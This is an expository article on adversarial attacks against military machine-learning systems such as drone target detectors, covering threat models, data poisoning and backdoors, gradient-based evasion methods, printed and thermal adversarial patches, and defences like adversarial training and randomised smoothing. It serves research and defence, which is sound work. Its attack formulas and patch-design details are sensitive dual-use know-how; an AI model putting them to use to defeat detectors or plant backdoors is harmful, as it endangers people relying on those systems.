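# Adversarial manipulation of military machine learning and the case for public funding of defences

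## How armed forces use machine learning and where an enemy can interfere

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These systems derive their behaviour from examples, so an attacker can change that behaviour by altering the examples or the material the finished system later processes, without needing a bug in the program. Researchers first studied such attacks on spam filters and image classifiers. Armed forces now use machine learning to find targets, steer vehicles and sort intelligence, and they can expect opponents with the motive and the means to make these systems fail.

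Adversarial attacks target the model. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a model as a collection of adjustable parameters, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between simple computing units. The network takes the pixel values of a picture and, through repeated multiplication and addition, produces a score for each possible answer, such as truck, tank or tractor.

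Nobody sets these parameters by hand. In training, a program runs the model on examples for which people have already supplied the right answer (labelled data), measures the error with a formula, the loss function, and adjusts the parameters so that the loss shrinks. It repeats this many times. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the output for input $x$ under parameters $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct answer, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss over $n$ examples:

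$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

After training, the model is ready for use, or inference. Its parameters stay fixed, at least until the next update, and it computes outputs for inputs that nobody has labelled. This works to the extent that the new inputs resemble the training examples. Lohn also stresses that training picks up whatever patterns the data contain. The procedure does not distinguish patterns the designers wanted from accidental ones or ones that somebody planted.

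### What armed forces use it for

The best-documented military case is Project Maven. The US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War in its own official papers) started it in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a command platform from the software company Palantir that sorts intelligence, recognises targets and merges data from several sensors into one picture (sensor fusion). Developers trained its vision models on millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. According to Palantir's public demonstrations,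 the system uses more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. NATO acquired a version in 2025.

Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes one Pentagon official who put Maven's user base at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January 2026, and another who credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during the campaign against Iran. Both officials were promoting the programme, and neither the user count nor the strike count measures accuracy. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in that war.

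Armed forces have more recently begun to use machine learning for staff work. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Department of War release on the ChatGPT version lists its intended uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

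The most useful public description of autonomous military vehicles is in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), though it covers test platforms rather than fielded systems. In it, the Pentagon's research agency asks for proposals on how to attack such vehicles in realistic trials. The ground vehicle will probably carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, laser ranging and radar. The rotary-wing drones, with missions such as reconnaissance and strike, will probably carry only the two kinds of camera. DARPA limits the work to discriminative models, which classify or detect, because it expects them to spread widely in near-term military systems. The work does not cover language models.

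### One drone's detector, from sensor to retraining

A diagram in DARPA's call shows how developers build and update the object detector on a multi-sensor drone, and where an adversary might interfere. Suppose the drone is used to find armoured vehicles.

The process begins with a sensor, such as a camera, which turns light into numbers. An enemy can interfere at this stage without breaking into a computer. It controls much of what stands in front of the camera, and can change the numbers with paint, netting, decoys or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that makes a detector err. An enemy can also attack the camera itself, and DARPA suggests using emissions that subtly disturb sensors across several parts of the spectrum.

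The footage goes into a data store, often alongside images that the developers bought or downloaded. An intruder could alter the store directly. Lohn writes that an attacker might instead tamper with the public data that many developers start from, or create false precedent for a model to learn from. In his example, a malware author first releases harmless code that resembles the malware, so that an antivirus model learns to treat both as safe. The military equivalent might be to let drones film many vehicles in a misleading configuration before a war. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and three allied countries, adds that bad third-party data can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one.

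Next, people draw boxes around the vehicles and name them. A bribed or careless labeller, or a hacker in the labelling firm's network, can attach the wrong names. Partly for this reason, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from US Army and intelligence laboratories, calls for a chain of custody for labels as well as images.

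An enemy could also tamper with the software used in training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) mentions the random number generator and third-party code libraries, which are often open source. Developers also commonly start from a model that someone else has trained, and that model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen signal activates.

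At deployment, the armed force sends the model's finished parameters to a server or to the drone. An enemy who intercepts the transfer could edit or copy them. A copy would let the enemy's engineers practise attacks at leisure before using them, and DARPA treats stealing parameters as a legitimate step for its own test attackers. An enemy might also recover the parameters from a drone that comes down intact.

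In flight, the detector processes each frame and passes bounding boxes and confidence scores to an operator or another program. The enemy can again change the scene or disturb the sensor, perhaps now using knowledge gained from a theft. Some interference at this stage doesn't involve machine learning. DARPA excludes from its exercises any attack that seizes a vehicle's steering without touching the model, and NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity.

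Finally, mission footage returns to the store and developers retrain the detector on it. An enemy with no access to the store can still influence some of its contents through what the drone films. Shipp and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" attack on models that look for unusual activity and train continually on live data. The attacker shifts the data in steps too small to set off an alarm, until the model classifies hostile activity as normal. NSA therefore wants fresh verification whenever new data enter a model. Damage at an early stage affects every later one, but Shipp and colleagues found in 2020 that much of the research on defence dealt only with the model.

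### Threat models

The danger to the drone depends on who is attacking as well as on the available entry points. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. Any claim that a detector is secure, or that someone has broken it, holds only for a particular threat model.

NIST groups attackers' goals into three types. Attackers may want to make the system produce wrong outputs of their choosing (an integrity violation), make it too slow or unreliable to use (an availability breakdown), or learn secrets about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). Shipp and colleagues list the purposes that wrong outputs can serve in attacks on network defences, and the list applies fairly directly to the drone. A missed detection can hide a tank, and a flood of false detections can keep operators from using the valid ones. A specific mistake can also provoke a specific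 reaction, such as firing a missile at a decoy.

NIST distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge, while in a black-box attack they have little or none and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how much damage an attacker could do in the worst case. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical.

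NIST classifies an attacker's access by whether they can control the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs during use, and whether they can query the model. The following hypothetical attackers show how the three elements combine for the drone.

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank crew | To go undetected | Almost nothing about the model | The tank's surface and surroundings |
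| An agent at the labelling firm | A blind spot for one type of vehicle | The images and the labelling rules | Labels, perhaps images |
| Engineers with a captured drone | A pattern that hides any vehicle | The parameters, if they can extract them | Nothing in the enemy's network, but they can test freely |
| An electronic warfare unit | A useless detector over one valley | The type of camera | The sensor, from a distance |

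A defence that stops the tank crew may not stop the agent. Demonstrations of attacks call for similar caution. DARPA observes that earlier research often assumed the attacker knew the model's internal workings ("white-box" knowledge) and directly controlled its input, and it treats the resulting success rates as an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve in the field.

### Attack and distribution shift

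Models also fail without enemy interference. A detector trained on summer footage of a dry plain may miss vehicles in snow. This problem, called distribution shift, occurs when operating conditions differ from training conditions. The NSA calls it data drift and treats it as a separate risk from maliciously modified data. It lists drift only for the last two of six stages in a system's life, deployment and operation, whereas malicious changes can enter as soon as data collection begins.

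An operator may not be able to tell whether a detector missed a tank because of unfamiliar conditions, such as snow, or because an enemy deceived it. Developers can address the first problem by adding snowy footage and retraining, but an enemy who loses one trick looks for another, and may pick it with the repair in mind. The two problems overlap, because an enemy who learns that the detector does badly in snow can wait for snow. DARPA's call accordingly describes both natural and deliberately induced errors as things an adversary could exploit. Broader training data is the remedy for unfamiliar conditions, but that alone gives no assurance against an enemy who searches for whatever gaps remain.

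This is also why good test results can mislead. An ordinary test runs the model on labelled examples held back from training and counts the correct answers. The score estimates how well the model will do on inputs that arise in the same way as the test examples. Suppose the drone's detector misses one vehicle in a hundred because of unlucky combinations of light and angle. It would then miss about one vehicle in a column of a hundred. But if the enemy finds a combination of paint and netting that reliably causes a miss, and uses it on all hundred, the detector will miss most or all of them despite its test score of 99 percent.

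Robust accuracy is the corresponding measure under attack. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes $\delta$ that the threat model permits. An example now counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every permitted change:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

A model's accuracy under the worst permitted change to each input cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy, as long as "no change" is permitted, and it can be far lower. Testers cannot measure it by trying every permitted change, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and there are too many combinations of small increases and decreases to test.

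In a demonstration by Lohn, a common image classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown, as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. This was a reasonable label, since the model had no category for universities. After a program made small changes to the image that a person would struggle to notice, the same classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The program ran on free computing time from Google. The attack was easy because the attacker could edit the image file directly, and the changes did not have to remain effective when captured by a camera on a moving aircraft.

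Poisoned training data can defeat a test in a different way. DARPA describes a hypothetical attacker who gains access to the data store developers use to retrain a vehicle's perception model. The attacker alters the data so that the model performs badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. More testing on those ranges would not expose the problem.

A wrong output does not necessarily lead to a wrong action. In Lohn's example, a self-driving car whose vision model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may still brake because its radar detects crossing traffic or the driver steps in. By that reasoning, DARPA's ground vehicle, with its five sources of data, has more backups than a drone with two cameras.

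### Two claims to examine

Those who want governments to act on these weaknesses rely on two claims. The military claim is that a capable enemy could exploit them in the field, with enough effect to be worth the trouble when jamming and plain camouflage are also available. Wendt called for defences on national security grounds in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory. He expected attacks to become common soon, but conceded that there was still little evidence of open attacks exploiting most of the weaknesses.

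The economic claim is that companies, if left to the market, will spend too little on such defences and on methods for learning from scarce data, so governments must pay for some of the work. Wendt wants government, universities and industry to build the defences together, but he does not explain why companies would fall short without public money. The two claims need separate evidence, because there is a military case for subsidising a repair only if the weakness makes a difference in battle and companies would not repair it for their own commercial reasons.

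## Deceiving a trained model through what it sees

An evasion attack changes a trained model's input but not the model itself. A tank crew can attempt one with paint, but has to know what to paint. Nobody can try every combination of pixel values, so attackers calculate, at least approximately, which permitted change would mislead the model most.

### Why many small changes add up

The calculation is exact for the simplest kind of model, a linear one. Such a model multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score, $w\cdot x$. Suppose that a high score means "vehicle" and that the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. A change $\delta$ moves the score by

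$$w\cdot(x+\delta)-w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$$

To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by the full $\varepsilon$, and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each input then contributes $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which is the most it can, so the largest possible shift is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

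Suppose an image has 10,000 inputs, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight has a size of 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attacker changes each input by one percent of its range, which a person would hardly notice. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 move it in the same direction, for a total of 1.0.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of the attacker's shift.

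Whether a change of 1.0 is large depends on the scale of the score. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic formula, a score of 0.5 means a 62 percent chance of a vehicle. The attack lowers the score to −0.5, or 38 percent, which flips the model's answer. The noise would typically move the 62 percent by about a quarter of a percentage point.

When all weights have the same size, the attacker's advantage over noise equals the square root of the number of inputs. It is 100 in this example and would be about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A detector can therefore do well in tests on grainy footage and still be easy to attack.

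### The gradient methods

Over a small enough range of inputs, a neural network is often close to linear, so its gradient there can take the place of a linear model's weights. The gradient lists how much the loss would change with a slight change in each input. During training, developers hold the examples fixed and compute how the loss changes with the parameters. An attacker does a very similar calculation for the pixels, with the parameters held fixed.

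Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, trace the history. Szegedy and colleagues first found that imperceptible changes could make a network err, using a comparatively expensive search. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

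This is the linear attack with the gradient in place of $w$. The sign is positive because the attacker wants the loss to rise. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, illustrates the attack with a photograph that a standard classifier labelled a robin with 98.23 percent confidence. One step, which changed no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range, produced a wrong label.

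The one-step method trusts a gradient measured at the original image, and that gradient becomes a worse guide the further the image moves. Madry and colleagues' answer, published in 2017, was to take many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to that limit. This method, projected gradient descent, became a standard test of models under white-box attack. It finds strong changes but may not find the strongest, so a model that withstands it may still fail against a better search.

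Both methods assume white-box knowledge and direct control of the input, the two assumptions behind DARPA's caution about laboratory success rates.

### From edited pixels to printed patterns

An enemy on the ground can affect the model's input only by changing the scene in front of the camera. Faint noise across the whole image is impractical here, because nobody can make such precise changes to an entire landscape. Physical attackers usually alter a small area instead, using any pattern they can manufacture. This altered area is called an adversarial patch, and it may be obvious to a person standing beside it.

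The target is also a detector, not the classifier in the formulas above. Many detectors, including the widely used YOLO family, propose many boxes and give each an objectness score, the model's confidence that the box contains an object. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. To hide a vehicle, the attacker looks for a pattern that pushes even the highest score near the vehicle below the threshold. Yan and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because a detector also estimates each box's position and filters overlapping boxes, and these stages can partly make up for a lowered score. Their patch attacks all the stages together.

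A pattern computed for a single photograph could fail as soon as the drone moved. Researchers therefore optimise it over a whole range of conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[S\big(x\oplus t(p)\big)\big]+\lambda_1 N(p)+\lambda_2 V(p)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ is a randomly chosen scene, and $t$ is a random transformation that imitates a change of viewing conditions. The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the patch into the scene, and $S$ is the highest objectness score in the result. $N$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $V$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

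Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, varied the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast and added noise. The choice of transformations affects the pattern. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, rotated their patches through a full circle because an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, and the resulting patterns were mostly circular.

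The penalty on abrupt jumps in colour makes a pattern easier to print, and it also strengthened the attack in digital tests reported in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026). Strips placed around a car cut the detector's score by 33 percent without the penalty and by 81 percent with a moderate one. A very heavy penalty smoothed the pattern almost to a single colour, and the reduction fell to 47 percent.

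Colour limits have a less predictable effect. Most researchers penalise departures from a generic list of printable colours. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could produce. They then built patches that differed only in the colours available. Restricting the patch to colours the printer could produce made it stronger against three of six conventional segmentation models, which label an image pixel by pixel, and weaker against two of four detectors. An attacker limited to an ordinary printer's colours therefore doesn't necessarily end up with a weaker patch.

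Distance is harder to overcome. Shrestha and colleagues consider a patch two metres wide, made of 256 elements across, in an image where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The patch then spans about 36 pixels, and each pixel averages roughly seven elements in each direction, so any finer detail is lost before the image reaches the model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US Air Force's research office, addresses this by grouping a patch's pixels into larger blocks of uniform colour, which survive the averaging better. It reports stronger attacks both on image files and in physical trials with screens and cardboard cut-outs of people.

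### Attacking a model the enemy has never seen

All of this still requires the target's gradient or a substitute for it. An attacker without the target model can train a similar model on similar data, or download a public one, compute the attack on that, and hope it also works on the target. An attack that does is said to transfer. Guo and colleagues mention other black-box methods, which send the target many inputs and learn from its outputs. People below a hostile drone can't see its model's outputs, so transfer is probably the most useful method for them.

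The linear model helps explain why attacks can transfer. Suppose a second model also has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and 60 percent of them have the same sign as their counterparts in the first. An attack computed on the first model shifts 6,000 contributions in the second in the direction the attacker wants and 4,000 in the opposite direction. The score still moves by 0.2, which is 20 times the typical effect of random noise. If only half the signs matched, as they would by chance, the attack would do no better than noise. Some of the attack can therefore carry over between models that are only modestly similar, and models trained on similar images for the same task may well be similar enough.

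The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer between actual detectors. Du and colleagues' review of earlier work describes some attacks on YOLOv2 that transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, and others that transferred poorly even to YOLOv3, its successor. Adhikari and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which patches made for YOLO fooled Faster R-CNN. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising one pattern against several models at once.

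Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count successes. Any large object on a car's roof hides some of the car, and a detector may miss the car for that reason alone. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their patches on one segmentation model and one detector, then tested them on a wider set of models. They compared each patch with a control of the same size and attributed most of the raw success against detectors to the presence of an object. After subtracting the control's effect, the success rate was at most 2.6 percent on any of four detectors, although some segmentation models were more vulnerable.

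Keeping a model secret therefore gives its owner some protection, though how much is uncertain. Du and colleagues point out that it is realistic to assume an attacker has full knowledge of a detector when its owner is known to have taken it from an open-source release. The more closely a military detector resembles a public one, the better the enemy's substitute will be.

### Aircraft and cars from above

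Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft study had an explicitly military purpose. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, carried it out with staff of the Dutch defence ministry's data laboratory. Its starting point was that drones collect far more footage than people can inspect. If software selects which images an operator looks at, the operator never sees an aircraft that the software misses. A brightly coloured patch could then conceal the aircraft as a camouflage net would, while covering much less of it.

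The team designed the patches on 2,200 image tiles containing aircraft and tested them on 850, all from a public collection of satellite and aerial photographs. The detector was YOLOv2. Computing one patch took about 30 hours on a single consumer graphics card. They measured the effect by average precision, which combines how many aircraft the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They also tested random-noise patches of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the aircraft.

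A patch one fifth as wide and one fifth as high as the aircraft's bounding box, covering 4 percent of its area, cut average precision to 5.6 percent, but a noise patch alone cut it to 52.3 percent. The pattern's own effect was clearer with a patch half as wide and half as high, covering 1 percent of the box. Average precision was then 37.8 percent with the pattern and 94.0 percent with noise.

Practical compromises weakened the attack. A patch lying beside the aircraft reduced average precision only to 83.3 percent, compared with 99.0 percent for noise, and a less colourful version of the small patch was also much less effective than the original. The large patch, when shrunk to the small patch's dimensions, lowered average precision by 23.6 points relative to noise, while the pattern designed at that size lowered it by 56.2 points.

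These figures come entirely from edited images. Adhikari and colleagues never put a printed patch on an aircraft, though they expected one to have a similar effect because printed patches had worked against person detectors.

A patch that hides an aircraft from one detector can reveal its position to another. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) of IQT Labs, part of the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, pasted ten existing patches, including TNO's, onto satellite images and trained a second detector to find the patches. It scored 0.999 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

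Van Etten then designed 24 patches of his own, some of them translucent, to hide vehicles in drone footage. On average they reduced the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. The patch detector scored 0.68, so the patches were on average easier to find than the unpatched vehicles. Two small black-and-white patches almost escaped detection, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12, and Van Etten suspects this was because they looked so unlike the patches he had used to train the detector. A defender with a patch detector would have to anticipate roughly what the enemy's patches look like.

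### What printing costs the attacker

Du and colleagues printed patches that they had optimised with full knowledge of a YOLOv3 car detector. They tested them on three cars in Australia, filming a side street from the tenth floor of a building (40 metres up) and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet for the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long, so that a driver could park between them. The table gives the average reduction in the detector's objectness score. Where results for the printed patches differed between cars or conditions, it lists each result or the range.

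| Patch and scene | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Ground strips, side street | 22% | 81% | 57%, 25% |
| Roof sheet, car park | 51% | 88% | 79%, 49%, 25% |

The roof sheet lost nothing on average when printed and filmed in the side street. The strips, which had been the stronger design on edited images, lost about 30 percent of their effect with one car and about 70 percent with another. In the car park the loss ranged from about 10 to about 70 percent. (The comparison is approximate, because the digital figures average the reduction for each car, while the printed ones compare average scores across video frames with and without the patch.)

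A patch can lower a car's detection score without hiding the car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the patch removes 25 percent, the new score is about 0.68, and a detector with the common threshold of 0.5 still reports it. The published results also do not include a test of a random pattern printed on a sheet. On edited images of the car park, a random pattern cut the score by 51 percent, more than the printed optimised pattern did on two of the three cars there. It remains unclear how much of the printed effect came from the pattern and how much came from covering a roof with paper.

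In June 2026, Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of the experiment with the same detector type and the same side street. The ground strips again worked better than the roof sheet, with a reduction of 86 percent against 73 percent. They did not add a second set of printed results. Their table of physical tests cites Du and colleagues and matches each of the 2021 figures, so the two papers together contain only one printed experiment.

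They do offer a plausible explanation for the strips' decline. Strips work by altering the car's surroundings, and small placement errors, a shifted viewpoint or a shadow can disrupt this. A roof sheet is fixed to the car itself.

Woo and Lee's digital results also support the worry about controls. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2 percent on unaltered images, 20.0 percent with a random pattern on the roof, and 6.0 percent with the optimised pattern. They attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but by this measure the random pattern alone accounts for about 70 percent of it.

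Another of their conclusions depends on the choice of measure. They find, as Du and colleagues did, that simulating rain, snow and fog while designing a patch makes it less effective. This is true of the average reduction in score, but their weather-trained patches lowered mean average precision more in all six comparisons. An armed force estimating the threat would care about missed vehicles, so it would be premature to conclude that attackers can't prepare for bad weather.

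Other physical tests from 2026 had mixed results. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that every camouflaged vehicle escaped detection, but the test used only a few images of 18-centimetre 3D-printed models in projected scenes. Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals and detected no effect. Their test could only rule out a success rate above 13.3 percent, and their simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the decals may have failed completely or worked as well as predicted. They also cite an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches to use against overhead detectors and concluded that the threat might be smaller than previous work had suggested.

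### Infrared and radar

Many military drones carry thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. A printed colour pattern has little effect on them unless the inks also change how much heat the surface gives off. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing attached squares of insulating material to the inside of clothing. Each square blocks body heat and appears dark in a thermal image. They chose the position and rotation of the squares by optimisation.

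The team built a three-dimensional model of a clothed person from real thermal photographs and varied it to imitate day and night, indoors and outdoors. They could then optimise the clothing for all viewing angles, whereas a flat patch on the chest works only from the front. Against YOLOv9, a much more recent detector than those in the aerial studies, the clothing succeeded 80 percent of the time indoors and 77 percent outdoors. Clothing with squares in random positions succeeded 27 and 23 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence than most of the printed aerial results, because the random squares affected body heat similarly and only the arrangement differed. The clothes look ordinary to a person without a thermal camera.

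The experiment tested the material on people, and the success rates do not carry over to tanks, which have an engine, a hot exhaust and far more surface to cover. An earlier infrared design by some of the same researchers took seven people 15 days to make, and Zhu and colleagues say the new one needs much less material and labour.

Backup sensors, such as those on DARPA's ground vehicle, do not rule out deception. Zhu and colleagues' review of earlier work includes objects designed to defeat visible-light and infrared detectors together, and a shape that fooled a laser-ranging detector when placed on the roof of a simulated car.

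Fooling radar would require different materials again, because an attacker in the field would have to change how a vehicle reflects radio waves. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture, and it works at night and through cloud. The mathematics of evasion still applies, since a recognition model processes that picture as an array of numbers. Bagley and colleagues list radar target recognition among the kinds of system that researchers have attacked, but they give no success rates, and the results for cameras are a poor guide to them.

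## Hardening models against deceptive inputs

An attacker searches for the permitted change to an input that raises a model's loss the most. In adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion, developers run the same search while they train the model and teach it to answer correctly on the altered inputs they find. This protects the model against the kinds of change they chose to search for, and developers choose faint noise much more often than printed patches.

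### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has altered each one:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker alters inputs to raise the model's loss, and in the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the parameters to lower it. A program works through the examples in small batches. It attacks each example, usually with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions. Because the parameters have changed, the program must compute new attacks for the next batch.

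Each step of the attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals for research on such defences, described adversarial training as promising but slow. It also pointed to a more serious limit, that attacks unlike those used in training still get through. A model trained to withstand faint noise across a whole image gains little protection against a bright patch on one part of it.

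Adversarial training usually also reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. A simplified example helps explain why. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each averaging 0.01 above its usual value when a vehicle is present and 0.01 below it when there is none. Each also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single input then gives the right answer only 51 percent of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 gives it 99.4 percent of the time, because the faint clues add up while the random variation mostly cancels.

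An attacker who shifts every input by 0.02 reverses every clue, and the sum is then right only 0.6 percent of the time. A robust model has to ignore clues smaller than the largest shift the attacker can make, even though they are useful when nobody is attacking.

The usual public benchmark is RobustBench, a leaderboard of defended models. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported a robust accuracy of 74 percent, which means their model failed on roughly one attacked image in four. The best ordinary models classify about 100 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*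 (2026) still listed the 2024 model first.

The loss in ordinary accuracy is smaller. The 2023 leader scored 93.27 percent on unaltered images and 71.07 percent under attack, according to an older copy of the leaderboard reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. Training it also required 50 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and still finds a substantial loss, so differences in network design do not explain it. The exception was on CIFAR-10, where some robust models matched or beat the ordinary one on unaltered images when the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead of to each value.

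All of these scores depend on the attacker staying within the budget. For one small network and one training recipe, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 47 percent at 8/255, 22 percent at 16/255 and 11 percent at 32/255, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among ten categories.

Larger models and more data help, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how accuracy under attack grows with both and predicted that it would level off near 90 percent. They also showed people some of the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Their best model's 74 percent is therefore better compared with 90 percent than with 100. Even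 so, they consider it impractical to close much of the gap by scaling alone. Their results are also for thumbnails, which have far fewer pixels than drone footage.

### A guarantee and its reach

A good score against today's attacks does not rule out a better attack tomorrow. Some defences come with a proof instead, and RobustBench cites work by Cohen and colleagues from 2019 as an example. Their method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. If $p$ is above one half, no change smaller than

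$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

The formula comes from the case where the boundary between two answers is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the image. A noisy copy stays on the right side with probability $p=\Phi(d/\sigma)$, which gives $d=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. An attacker must push the image at least that far before half the copies land on the wrong side. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given $p$, a flat boundary is the worst case for the defender, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

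With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

Compare that with a patch covering 5 percent of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The patch covers about 7,526 of the image's 150,528 values. If it changes each by 0.5, its size is

$$\sqrt{7{,}526\times 0.5^2}\approx 43$$

This is 68 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee covers a change of 0.5 to one value in the image, but not a change of 0.5 to each of two values.

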